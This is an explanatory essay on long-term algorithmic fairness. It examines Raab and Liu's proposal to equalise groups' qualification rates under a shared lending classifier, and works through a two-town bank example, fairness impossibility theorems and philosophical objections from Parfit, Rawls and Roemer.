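# Equal qualification rates as long-term fairness: the argument under a shared classifier, and how feedback can undo it

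## What are qualification rates, shared classifiers and long-term fairness?

Banks, employers and colleges often make decisions that depend on something they cannot observe. A bank, for example, wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan, but has only a credit history to go by. A classifier is a rule that turns such evidence into a yes or a no, and computers now commonly learn these rules from records of past cases. The field of algorithmic fairness studies how the resulting decisions affect different groups of people. Much of its early work treated the population as fixed. Research on long-term fairness drops that assumption, because receiving or being denied a loan, job or college place may change people.

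In *Unintended Selection*, the computer scientists Raab and Liu (2021) propose that long-term fairness means making the share of qualified people equal across groups. They consider a decision-maker who applies the same rule to everyone, in a population where some groups have a smaller share of qualified people than others. Their example is a regional bank that offers one standard loan to several isolated communities in which everybody applies, though two communities are enough here.

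### The bank and the two towns

Let the towns be Ashby and Barton, with 1,000 applicants each. An applicant is qualified (Y = 1) if they would repay the loan in full, and unqualified (Y = 0) otherwise. Qualification is a fact about the applicant, not the bank's opinion or a judgement of moral worth. The qualification rate of a group g, written s_g, is the share of its members who are qualified. Suppose that 900 applicants in Ashby and 600 in Barton would repay. The rates are then 90 and 60 per cent, the qualification gap is 30 percentage points, and the overall rate, written s̄, is 75 per cent.

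The bank sees the feature X, in this case a credit score. Its decision Ŷ is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The bank uses a shared classifier, which means it ignores which town an applicant lives in.

Raab and Liu also assume that features are group-independent, and much of their argument depends on this. The assumption means that qualified people have the same distribution of scores in every community, and that unqualified people also have their own distribution that is the same in every community. Once the bank knows whether someone would repay, knowing their address would not help it predict their score. Ashby has more good borrowers than Barton, but good borrowers in both places have the same distribution of scores.

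### Why the bank uses a cut-off, and what moves it

Suppose the bank earns 100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 300 on a default. If an applicant's chance of repaying is p, a loan brings in 100p − 300(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds for an applicant with score x:

odds of repayment = [q₁(x) / q₀(x)] × [s̄ / (1 − s̄)]

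Here q₁(x) and q₀(x) measure how common the score x is among qualified and among unqualified people. The second bracket holds the odds before the bank has looked at any score, and the first corrects them for the score. If the first bracket rises steadily with x, as Raab and Liu assume, the odds cross the break-even point only once. The bank therefore lends to everyone above a single score φ and to nobody below it. (Without that assumption it might prefer middling scores to high ones, and no single cut-off would do.) The threshold solves

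q₁(φ) / q₀(φ) = ξ × (1 − s̄) / s̄

where ξ is the ratio of the two stakes, 300/100 = 3 in the example. More generally, ξ is what the bank saves by refusing an unqualified applicant, divided by what it gains by accepting a qualified one. This is the first theorem in Raab and Liu, who adapted the equation from a 1993 model of hiring by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury.

The equation depends on the population's qualifications only through s̄. When s̄ rises, the right-hand side shrinks, so the left-hand side must shrink too. Since the left-hand side increases with the score, φ must fall. For example, a bank that expects more of its applicants to repay will accept lower scores.

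This numerical example uses the score curves from Raab and Liu's simulations, which are two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 for qualified people and on −1 for unqualified people. The ratio q₁(x)/q₀(x) is then e²ˣ, and φ equals half the natural logarithm of the right-hand side. At an overall rate of 75 per cent, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25/0.75 = 1, so the threshold φ is 0. The last two columns of the table give the shares of qualified and of unqualified applicants whom the bank accepts.

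| Overall qualification rate | Score threshold | Qualified accepted | Unqualified accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.35 | 74% | 9% |
| 75% | 0.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 85% | −0.32 | 91% | 25% |

The towns are therefore linked through the bank even if their residents never meet. If Barton's rate rose from 60 to 80 per cent, the overall rate would reach 85 per cent and the bank would relax its threshold everywhere. Approvals in Ashby would rise from 77 to 84 per cent although nobody there had changed.

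Ignoring addresses also costs the bank money. Among applicants with a score of 0, 90 per cent of those from Ashby would repay, but only 60 per cent of those from Barton. If the bank could set a separate threshold for each group, it would choose about −0.55 for Ashby and 0.35 for Barton. The shared classifier accepts Barton applicants with lower scores than that policy would.

### Measuring today's decisions

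A classifier's true positive rate is the share of qualified people it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it accepts. With the threshold at 0, the bank's decisions are as follows, with percentages rounded.

| Applicants accepted | Ashby | Barton |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 756 of 900 | 504 of 600 |
| Unqualified | 16 of 100 | 64 of 400 |
| All | 772 of 1,000 | 568 of 1,000 |

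Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in all groups. The bank fails this standard because it accepts 772 of 1,000 applicants (77 per cent) in Ashby and 568 of 1,000 (57 per cent) in Barton. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced two other standards. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, and the bank meets it, since 756/900 and 504/600 are both 84 per cent. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, and the bank meets it too, since 16/100 and 64/400 are both 16 per cent. If the bank had accepted 100 of Barton's unqualified applicants instead of 64, it would still meet equal opportunity but not equalised odds.

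Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity for two reasons. First, it can rule out perfect prediction. A bank that knew who would repay would accept 900 people in Ashby and 600 in Barton, which violates demographic parity. Second, it allows careless selection. The bank could accept exactly the 600 qualified people in Barton, choose 600 people at random in Ashby, and still satisfy demographic parity.

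The bank satisfies equalised odds because it uses the same threshold for every town. Raab and Liu prove that, where features are group-independent, a policy of score thresholds satisfies equalised odds if and only if the threshold is the same for every group. A shared classifier therefore satisfies equalised odds however far apart the towns' qualification rates are.

### Fair decisions and fair states

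All of these criteria describe a single round of lending. Raab and Liu call them "normative present fairness". *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey by Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), classes such criteria as static fairness, which often assumes a constant environment, and uses long-term fairness as an umbrella term for several concerns about what happens over time. Here, long-term fairness is judged by the condition a population ends up in. A lender could treat equally creditworthy people identically every year while one town's share of creditworthy people stayed far below the other's.

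Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, argue that people seldom want non-discrimination purely for its own sake. People who support affirmative action often hope for a society in which the groups no longer differ in their qualifications and the policy is no longer needed. This is a claim about motives, and someone who values equal treatment for itself need not accept it. But it explains why a policy can satisfy a rule about decisions and still disappoint its supporters if the gap in qualifications remains.

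Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, ask whether a lender should seek parity in its decisions or in the outcomes that follow, and train lending algorithms on each goal in a simulated economy. Under equal opportunity, between 15 and 26 per cent of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When one version of the algorithm aimed instead at equal average wealth, the wealth gap closed and the lender kept about two-thirds of its maximum profit. However, the simulation favours generous lending, because borrowers who default end up no poorer than before and a bad loan can hurt only the bank. Wealth is also a different target from the ability to repay. The experiment is better evidence that the two goals differ than it is for any particular forecast.

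### The loop from decisions to new data

A population reaches one state or another through a feedback loop. The bank uses its data to estimate how scores relate to repayment, then sets a threshold. Applicants and their neighbours learn the result. Some people then build a credit history or look for better-paid work, while others neglect their finances. These choices change the qualification rates, the bank retrains its classifier on the changed population, and the threshold moves.

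In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) model the middle of the loop by adding the people who stay qualified to those who become qualified. Suppose that in both towns nine in ten qualified people stay qualified and two in ten unqualified people become qualified. The number of qualified people goes from 900 to 810 + 20 = 830 in Ashby, and from 600 to 540 + 80 = 620 in Barton. The overall qualification rate falls to 72.5 per cent, and the bank raises its threshold from 0 to about 0.06. The stricter threshold changes who gets a loan, which may in turn change the rates at which people stay or become qualified.

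In this example the gap narrows from 30 points to 21, but only because of how the example assumes people behave. Zhang and colleagues note that a loan can help people or reduce their motivation to stay qualified. Raab and Liu assume that people imitate successful neighbours, in which case a gap can last indefinitely. *FairSense*, a 2025 framework for simulating such systems, distinguishes balancing loops, which resist change and so keep a system stable, from reinforcing loops, which drive it further from where it began. A balancing loop may still hold two towns steady at unequal rates.

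When the rates stop changing, the population is at an equilibrium, which is stable if the rates return to it after a small disturbance. In most models of this kind, the decision-maker is myopic, meaning that it maximises its return in each round without considering how its decisions will change the next round's applicants.

Two complications arise when the bank collects new data. First, a group's rate can change even if no individual does, because, as Mouzannar and colleagues point out, different people may choose to apply. They nevertheless assume that individuals really change when they discuss social equality. Raab and Liu avoid the problem by assuming that everyone applies. Second, the bank observes repayment only among people it lent to, a condition known as selective labels. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that equality among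 accepted applicants does not guarantee equality in the population. If the bank tightened its standard in Barton until borrowers there repaid as often as borrowers in Ashby, its records would contain no gap, even though the towns' rates were still 90 and 60 per cent. Raab and Liu avoid this problem too, by assuming that the bank learns the true relation between score and repayment before it sets each threshold.

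### The proposal

In Raab and Liu's model, the towns differ only in size and initial qualification rate. The bank applies one rule, and equally qualified people look alike to it, so the 20-point gap in approvals between Ashby and Barton can come only from the gap in qualification. Raab and Liu conclude that they may treat the elimination of qualification gaps "as a realization of long-term fairness in this setting".

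Raab and Liu's general idea of long-term fairness is that groups should become equal over time in whatever hidden variables cause their outcomes to differ. Qualification is the only such variable in the model because the assumptions rule out every other candidate. If good borrowers in Barton had lower scores than good borrowers in Ashby, equal qualification rates would not produce equal approvals. The groups Raab and Liu describe are communities whose members learn from one another and not from outsiders. They doubt that race or sex always marks such a boundary, so these groups are not necessarily those of discrimination law.

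The goal is older than their paper. Mouzannar and colleagues had already defined "social equality" as a gap that shrinks towards zero over time from any starting point. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (2024) describes equal expected qualification as a common way to characterise equality between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues call it "qualification parity" and list it alongside equal opportunity.

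There are other definitions of long-term fairness, and some are closer to equal qualification rates than they look. *Equal Improvability* (2022) takes long-term fairness to mean that groups end up with the same distribution of features. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) limits the difference between the groups' average scores after a policy has taken effect. In the example of the two towns, either condition, if met exactly, is equivalent to equal qualification rates. Each town's scores are a mixture of the same two bell curves, in proportions set by its qualification rate. The average score is therefore 0.8 in Ashby and 0.2 in Barton, and the averages can be equal only if the rates are.

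Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, disagree more seriously with the proposal. They ask that people in different groups gain equally in qualification, on average, under the decision-maker's policy. If a lending policy raised Ashby's qualification rate from 90 to 95 per cent and Barton's from 60 to 65, and each newly qualified person counted as the same gain, the policy would meet their standard even though the 30-point gap remained.

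## Why would unequal outcomes trace back to unequal qualification rates?

Before introducing their proposal, Raab and Liu write that "unequal group qualification rates cause any statistical group-level disparities" in the classifier's decisions. This claim rests on a few lines of algebra, which also show how far the word "cause" is justified.

### From two assumptions to one formula

With group-independent features, equally qualified applicants have the same distribution of scores in every town. If the bank applies one score threshold to everyone, every town therefore has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR).

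Everyone the bank accepts in group g is either qualified or unqualified. Adding the two kinds together gives

acceptance rate = s_g × TPR + (1 − s_g) × FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × s_g

Every group therefore lies on the same straight line, at a point that its qualification rate fixes. Subtracting one group's acceptance rate from another's removes the FPR that stands alone:

acceptance gap = (TPR − FPR) × qualification gap

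Suppose the bank also serves a third town, Colby, where only 300 of 1,000 applicants would repay, compared with 600 in Barton. The score curves are the same as before, and a threshold of 0 lies one standard deviation from the centre of each, so the TPR is again 0.84 and the FPR 0.16. The bank accepts 0.16 + 0.68 × 0.6, or about 57 per cent, of applicants in Barton and 0.16 + 0.68 × 0.3, or about 36 per cent, in Colby.

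The formula holds at any shared threshold, profitable or not. The table shows the two towns at four thresholds. The third, 0.65, would earn the bank the most if it served only Barton and Colby.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Accepted in Barton | Accepted in Colby | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 50% | 78.6% | 64.3% | 14.3 |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 56.8% | 36.3% | 20.5 |
| 0.65 | 64% | 5% | 40.2% | 22.6% | 17.6 |
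| 2 | 16% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 4.9% | 4.7 |

The qualification gap is 30 points in every row. The acceptance gap is widest at a threshold of 0, which best separates qualified from unqualified people, and narrows when the bank becomes very lenient or very strict. A gap that is narrow in points can still be large in proportion. In the last row, an applicant from Barton is about twice as likely to get a loan as one from Colby.

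The same multiplier, TPR minus FPR, applies when the population changes and the classifier does not. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) studies several such changes, including "label shift", in which qualification rates change but the score distributions among qualified and among unqualified people stay the same. The TPR and FPR therefore stay the same too. For two groups, the acceptance gap can grow by at most the multiplier times the combined size of the changes in their qualification rates. At a threshold of 0, if Barton's rate rose by 5 points and Colby's fell by 5, the acceptance gap would grow by 6.8 points, the most the bound allows. If both rates rose by 5 points, the gap would not change.

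Chen and colleagues conclude from this that a change in qualification rates affects an accurate classifier's decisions more than a nearly random one's. If its credit score predicted perfectly, the bank would accept 60 per cent of applicants in Barton and 30 per cent in Colby. The acceptance gap would widen from 20.5 points to 30 even though neither town had changed.

### What a shared threshold makes equal

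A shared threshold satisfies equalised odds because it gives both towns equal TPRs and equal FPRs. The other half of Raab and Liu's theorem is that thresholds that differ between towns cannot satisfy it. If the bank raises the threshold in one town, the share of qualified applicants above it must fall, because their scores cover the whole range without gaps. Each TPR therefore corresponds to only one threshold, and two towns with the same TPR must have the same threshold. This proof doesn't use the FPR, so equal opportunity and equalised odds are equivalent for threshold policies in this setting.

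Demographic parity requires an acceptance gap of zero, which occurs only if the groups' qualification rates are equal or the true positive rate (TPR) equals the false positive rate (FPR). Since qualified people tend to score higher, the TPR exceeds the FPR at every finite threshold. So if qualification rates differ, only accepting everybody or accepting nobody achieves parity.

In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) reach a similar result for classifiers in general. They use a hypothetical mortgage lender to show how equal acceptance rates and equalised odds can both hold when groups repay at different rates. The lender has 6,000 applications from experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, a tenth of whom would. It selects 30 per cent of the good applicants and 30 per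 cent of the bad ones in each group. This meets both conditions, but it is no better than choosing at random, because a third of the selected experienced workers and a tenth of the selected young workers would repay, the same proportions as among all applicants.

Precision, the share of accepted people who are qualified, also differs between the towns. At a threshold of 0, the bank accepts 504 qualified and 64 unqualified applicants in Barton, so about 89 per cent of its borrowers there repay. In Colby it accepts 252 qualified and 111 unqualified applicants, and about 69 per cent repay. The bank accepts the same share of unqualified applicants in both towns, but Colby has more of them.

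The difference is there before the bank draws any line. Bayes' rule, applied to one town instead of the whole population, gives

odds of repayment in group g = [q₁(x) / q₀(x)] × [s_g / (1 − s_g)]

The first bracket, the evidence in the score, is the same in both towns. The second is 1.5 in Barton and 0.43 in Colby, so at every score the odds of repayment are 3.5 times as high in Barton. An applicant who scores 0 has a 60 per cent chance of repaying in Barton and a 30 per cent chance in Colby. At a score of 1, the chances are 92 and 76 per cent. An applicant from Colby has to score about 0.63 higher than one from Barton to be as likely to repay.

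### Why the bank cannot equalise everything

The bank could try to repair precision by giving up the shared threshold. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed what that must cost, by rearranging the definitions into a single equation:

FPR = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

If two groups have different qualification rates, a classifier cannot have the same precision, TPR and FPR for both unless it makes no false positives. To raise precision in Colby to 89 per cent, the bank would have to raise the threshold there to about 0.89. It would then accept only 54 per cent of Colby's qualified applicants, compared with 84 per cent of Barton's.

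Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. (A positive prediction is unfavourable to the defendant here.) In the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Precision was about the same for both groups at cut-offs of 4 and above. If the TPRs had also been equal, the equation would give an FPR for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The TPRs actually differed, and journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to get a high-risk rating. The company that made COMPAS defended it by pointing to its equal precision.

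So a single cut-off gave COMPAS roughly equal precision but unequal error rates, while it gives the bank equal error rates but unequal precision. The patterns differ because the scores carry different kinds of information. A given COMPAS score went with roughly the same chance of reoffending in both groups, a property called calibration. The bank's credit score is not calibrated, as the 60 and 30 per cent at a score of 0 show, but it has the same distribution among qualified people in both groups. Knowing only that an institution applies one cut-off to everyone is therefore not enough to tell which pattern to expect.

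Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict does not depend on yes-or-no decisions. The bank could instead give each applicant a score between 0 and 1, meant as a probability of repayment. Their first condition, calibration within groups, requires that among the people in a group who receive the score v, a share v are qualified. The other two, the balance conditions, require that qualified people receive the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too.

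Call the average for qualified people y and the average for unqualified people x. Calibration means that the numbers handed out in a town add up to its count of qualified people. Per applicant, this gives

Barton: 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6

Colby: 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the bank predicts everyone perfectly. If qualification rates are unequal and prediction is imperfect, at least one condition must fail. The theorem also covers rules that use group membership, so asking for addresses would not help.

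The fairness conditions conflict less when they only have to hold approximately. If each holds to within 1 per cent, the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues still allows qualification rates to differ by about 10 points. If the rates differ by more than that, the average score for qualified people must be at least about 0.9.

A bank that ignores addresses loses calibration within each town. It would estimate a 45 per cent chance of repayment for everyone in Barton and Colby with a score of 0, which is too low for one town and too high for the other. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that such errors give a decision-maker a clear incentive to treat the groups differently.

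If Colby's rate rises to 60 per cent, the two equations become one and the contradiction disappears. But in the general setting of Kleinberg and colleagues, equal rates guarantee only that the bank can satisfy all three conditions by giving everybody the same number, which is useless for lending. Whether a more informative rule also satisfies them depends on the features.

The bank's features are group-independent, so qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both towns, and so do unqualified people. Once the qualification rates also match, the towns are statistically identical. Any rule that ignores addresses will then produce equal acceptance rates, error rates and precision, and the bank's best estimates will be calibrated in both towns. The strongest technical reason for singling out the qualification gap is that closing it satisfies all of these criteria together without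 requiring the bank to make its predictions any worse.

### What "trace back" establishes

The acceptance-gap formula is an accounting identity, and it is a special case of a longer one that needs neither assumption. For any two groups A and B, Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, split the gap into three parts:

acceptance gap = s_A × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − s_A) × (FPR_A − FPR_B) + (s_A − s_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

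A single threshold and group-independent features make the first two parts zero. If either assumption fails, those parts are generally nonzero. If the bank set the most profitable threshold for each town separately, it would choose 0.35 in Barton and 0.97 in Colby, and accept 48 and 17 per cent of applicants respectively. The gap would be 31 points instead of 17.6, and part of it would come from Colby's stricter threshold.

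The formula can still fail when group membership is hidden from the classifier, if equally qualified people in different groups have different features. Rivas and Frank trained a standard model on the Adult income dataset to predict who earned more than $50,000, without giving it each person's sex. The model still correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, with a gap of about 12 percentage points.

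When the two assumptions don't hold, there may be no single answer to how much of a gap comes from qualification. Suppose the bank's threshold is still 0, but its TPR in Colby is 74 per cent instead of 84. The acceptance gap is then 23.4 points. The part due to qualification rates is 17.4 points if Barton is group A and 20.4 if Colby is. Both calculations are correct, and the algebra gives no reason to prefer one. Under the two assumptions, the choice of group A doesn't matter, because the other parts of the gap are zero either way.

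Even then, the gap equals the difference in qualification rates multiplied by TPR minus FPR, and the second factor depends on the bank's rule. A lottery would make the TPR equal to the FPR and close the acceptance gap without making anyone in Colby more likely to repay. The claim that unequal approvals trace back to unequal qualification rates therefore assumes an informative rule shared by both towns. Under that rule, only a difference in qualification rates can make the towns' approval rates differ, so equalising qualification rates would remove the gap.

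That conclusion still holds when the bank adjusts its threshold in response. If Colby's rate rose to 60 per cent, the bank in the third row of the table would lower its threshold from 0.65 to 0.35. Approvals would reach 48 per cent in both towns, up from 40 per cent in Barton and 23 per cent in Colby.

None of this explains why Colby's rate was half of Barton's. The formula would contain the same 0.3 whether the cause was a closed factory or decades of refused loans. Using the identity this way also assumes that Y records what it is supposed to. Chouldechova points out that the COMPAS data record only the offences that the authorities detected, and that American police forces were solving 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the recorded gap between the groups differs from the true gap.

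The claim that unequal qualification rates cause unequal outcomes is safest when limited to a single round of decisions. In the same paper, Raab and Liu attribute the persistence of unequal qualification rates to the classifier's policy, which reverses the explanation. Both claims can be true because this year's approvals help determine who will be qualified next year.

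## Does making the rates equal amount to fairness?

Equal qualification rates would lead to equal approval rates under the bank's single threshold. Calling that result fair is a moral judgement, and Raab and Liu make it only for their setting, where they assume that repaying a loan is desirable.

### The case for equal rates

While qualification rates differ, a bank that wants equal approval rates and still wants to pick out good borrowers must keep separate thresholds for the two towns, possibly forever. When Raab and Liu simulated compulsory demographic parity, the population settled into what Coate and Loury called a "patronizing equilibrium", in which the less qualified group stays less qualified but gets loans anyway. Once qualification rates are equal, a group preference is no longer needed. Raab and Liu's own remedy also treats the groups differently, but its adjustments depend on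 the size of the gap and end when the gap closes.

Equal rates also take the heat out of a dispute about responsibility. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, compare the benefit a person actually receives, a, with the benefit the person should receive given only the things for which society holds people accountable, d. The difference is the person's advantage:

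u = a − d

Equality of opportunity then requires that people with the same d have the same distribution of u, whatever their circumstances. Suppose a is the loan decision. If people are held responsible for whether they would repay, d equals Y, and the requirement becomes equalised odds. If d is the same for everybody, the requirement becomes demographic parity.

When the two towns' qualification rates are 90 and 60 per cent, a bank that selects at all by creditworthiness cannot satisfy both requirements, so it has to take a side on whether people in Barton are accountable for their lower rate. When the rates are equal and the features are group-independent, one threshold satisfies both requirements. The bank can then treat the two towns fairly by either standard without deciding who is to blame.

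### Equal because both are low

The definition compares two rates and ignores how high they are. Suppose Ashby's main employer closes and the town's rate falls from 90 to 60 per cent, while Barton stays the same. The gap disappears, but 300 fewer people can repay a loan and nobody is better off. Parfit (2012), the philosopher who named the levelling-down objection, raised it against people who think inequality is bad in itself. They seem committed to saying that things improve in at least one respect when inequality disappears, even if that happens only because somebody is made worse off.

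The shared classifier leaves the people at the bottom worse off, whereas in the usual philosophical example they merely gain nothing. When an employer closes in another town, the overall qualification rate falls from 75 to 60 per cent, and the bank raises its threshold from 0 to 0.35. Approvals in Barton then drop from 57 to 48 per cent, and about 59 of its good borrowers lose their loans.

An egalitarian can reply that equality is one value among several, and that the lost qualifications outweigh it here. Parfit thought this reply missed the point, because a moral theory has to give a plausible account of which facts make an outcome better, as well as reach the right overall verdict. The egalitarian still has to say that the closure makes things better in one respect. Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection, so philosophers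 have not settled it.

Egalitarians can respond to this problem in two ways, and both make the qualification gap less important. One is to object to how people produce or maintain an inequality rather than to the inequality itself. Egalitarians who take this view have no reason to welcome the gap's closure. The view fits Raab and Liu's model quite well, since they blame the bank's policy for the gap's persistence. But it judges the fairness of the policy, and treats the qualification rates only as evidence about it.

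The other way is the priority view, which Parfit defended. It holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, and it gives no weight to equality as such. If an unqualified person in Ashby is as badly off as one in Barton, helping either of them qualify matters equally. A bank that held this view would have more people to help in Barton, which has 400 unqualified people to Ashby's 100, but it would have no reason to care about the gap in qualification rates itself.

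The obvious fix is to require rates that are both equal and high, but this leaves open who should bear any losses. Raab and Liu's remedy holds the overall rate constant while the gap closes. If Ashby starts at 90 per cent and Barton, a town of the same size, starts at 60, both would end at 75. Barton would have 150 more people able to repay, and Ashby 150 fewer. This is not levelling down, because Barton gains, but Ashby's residents could fairly ask why their town should lose for that to happen.

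### Opportunity and effort

Equality of opportunity is a family of views that differ on whether fairness requires equal rates. The libertarian version is the least demanding of those that Heidari and colleagues list. It allows a bank to use any algorithm, even one that takes race or gender into account, as long as the bank respects people's privacy rights. Formal equality of opportunity, or careers open to talents, is somewhat more demanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* describes it, posts go to the most qualified, whether or not their parents are nobles or friends of the king. Heidari and colleagues give the example of an employer who applies the same educational requirement to both sexes. The employer complies even if prejudice keeps women out of higher education. So does the bank when the rates are 90 and 60 per cent. On this view equal rates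 are not necessary for fairness. They are not sufficient either, because a bank could refuse everybody from Barton after the rates had become equal.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls wanted more than open competition. In his view, as Stanford University's *Fair Equality of Opportunity* summarises it, a person has a fair chance when the prospect of success depends on native talent and the willingness to use it, not on social class or background. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) puts this as "Equally talented babies should have equal life prospects", and stresses that Rawls was concerned with the chance to develop qualifications from childhood onward.

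In Raab and Liu's model, people copy their neighbours. A baby born in Barton grows up among fewer people who can repay a loan, and for that reason alone is less likely to become someone who can. Since the model makes the two towns alike in every other way, the gap violates Rawls's principle, and closing it is necessary for fairness. Outside the model, this conclusion also requires assuming that talent and willingness are equally common in both places. That assumption is harder to defend for willingness, because upbringing shapes it.

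Equal qualification rates are not sufficient for fairness in Rawls's sense. Suppose half the people in each of two towns are talented. In Ashby, 90 per cent of the talented people and 60 per cent of the rest become qualified. In Barton, 75 per cent of each group do. Both towns have an overall rate of 75 per cent, but talented people have worse prospects if they are born in Barton.

Rawls's principle, as economists usually formalise it, compares people's effort without adjusting for their circumstances. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, objects that effort also depends on circumstances. He groups people with the same circumstances into types and measures how hard each person has tried by their rank within their type. Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference with four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Rawls's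 principle requires equal prospects for Alice and Bob, while Roemer's requires them for Alice and Ben, because each has the most education among applicants of their sex.

Roemer's usual formula tells society to choose the policy that maximises

∫₀¹ min_t v_t(π) dπ

Here v_t(π) is the outcome for the person at rank π in type t, where ranks run from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The formula takes the worst outcome across types at each rank, then averages these over the ranks.

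To apply this to qualification, let the towns be the types, and let the outcome be 1 for a qualified person and 0 for an unqualified one. Roemer assumes that more effort brings a better outcome, other things equal, so the qualified people in Barton are those ranked above 0.4 and those in Ashby are those ranked above 0.1. Two people at the same rank between 0.1 and 0.4 have tried equally hard by his measure, but only the one who lives in Ashby qualifies. The worse of the two towns' outcomes is therefore 0 up to rank 0.4 and 1 above it, and its average over all ranks is 0.6, the lower of the two qualification rates.

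Under Roemer's theory, applied in this way, society should raise the lowest qualification rate as far as it can. Equal rates come closer to being sufficient for fairness on this theory than on the other views, because people of the same rank then fare alike in both towns. The theory also gives no credit for levelling down, since the formula yields 0.6 whether Ashby's rate is 90 per cent or 60.

Whether equal rates amount to fairness depends on which advantage is studied and which circumstances are counted. Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, leaves both choices to the researcher. Suppose both towns reach a qualification rate of 75 per cent, but the nearest college is ten minutes from Ashby and two hours from Barton. The towns are equal if the advantage is qualification, but not if it is income after the cost of becoming qualified. *Fairness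 in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) therefore considers both people's starting qualifications and the effort they must make over time to obtain a favourable decision.

Raab and Liu can answer the charge that equal rates conceal unequal burdens, but only within their model. They assume that being qualified and accepted, or qualified and refused, is worth the same in every group, so there are no unequal burdens to conceal. For real towns, one would have to measure the burdens, and comparing them is hard. David Jenkins, a critic of Roemer, doubts that anyone can straightforwardly compare the efforts of people who live in radically unequal circumstances.

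### People and losses that a rate leaves out

A town's qualification rate is an average, so two towns can have equal rates even when the districts within one differ widely. For example, Ashby and Barton could both be at 75 per cent, with Ashby the same throughout. Barton could have two districts of equal size with rates of 95 and 55 per cent, a gap of 40 points.

Roemer would not object to every such difference. In *How to Equalize Opportunities* (2009), he aims for equality across types but allows inequality within them, because he thinks people who try harder should do better. But he warned in 2002 that any circumstance the researcher leaves out gets counted as effort. If one district has worse schools, its residents belong to a separate type.

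A defender of equal rates can say the same thing and compare districts as well as towns. The definition does not change, but somebody has to decide how finely to divide the population. Jabbari and Wang, in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, concede this weakness in their own standard, which compares average scores. Their standard does not guarantee fairness to individuals, and it cannot rule out "fairness gerrymandering", where a policy looks fair to each listed group while harming a smaller group within or across them.

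Equal qualification rates also don't prevent the bank from refusing good borrowers. With both towns at 75 per cent and the threshold at 0, it still refuses about 119 of the 750 good borrowers in each town in every round. It may refuse more of them before the rates become equal. Raab and Liu's remedy raises the threshold for the less qualified group, because near the stable equilibrium in their model a stricter standard encourages people to qualify. If the bank raised the threshold from 0 to 0.2 in Barton, the town with fewer qualified people, it would refuse about 30 more of Barton's 600 good borrowers in each round.

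Raab and Liu acknowledge that long-term fairness can conflict with fairness in each round, which they describe as a tension between ends and means. They suggest softening it by combining the group adjustments with a more lenient threshold for everyone, so that the bank refuses nobody whom the shared classifier would have accepted. This protects the good borrowers in Barton, although the bank gives up some profit. It also answers this objection better than saying that the end justifies the refusals.

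The objection that equal rates do not make up for past losses is harder to answer. A shopkeeper in Barton whom the bank wrongly refused twenty years ago may have lost the shop, and a town-wide rate of 75 per cent does not bring it back. The people counted in the new rate may not be the people who suffered under the old one. Jabbari and Wang present their standard as a form of restorative justice because it requires the decision-maker to invest in the group with the lower average score. But the investment goes to the group's present members, so it restores the group's position without repaying anyone in particular. The best defence is that a goal for the population need not also compensate individuals, and that a society can pursue both. Equal wealth, the target in the simulation by Palit and colleagues, would reflect some of these losses.

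### Who decides what counts as qualified

Raab and Liu count applicants as qualified if they would repay in full, which depends partly on the loan. If the bank doubled its interest rate, some borrowers who could have managed the old payments would default, and qualification rates would fall even though nobody's income or habits had changed. A bank could also bring both towns' qualification rates close to 100 per cent by offering loans so small that almost anyone could repay them.

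Other definitions give the institution even more control. In *Equal Improvability*, an "unqualified" person is anyone the classifier rejects, so an institution can change who is qualified by moving its threshold. Heidari and colleagues point out a related problem: the salary that would get the best performance from an employee is not always the one the employee deserves.

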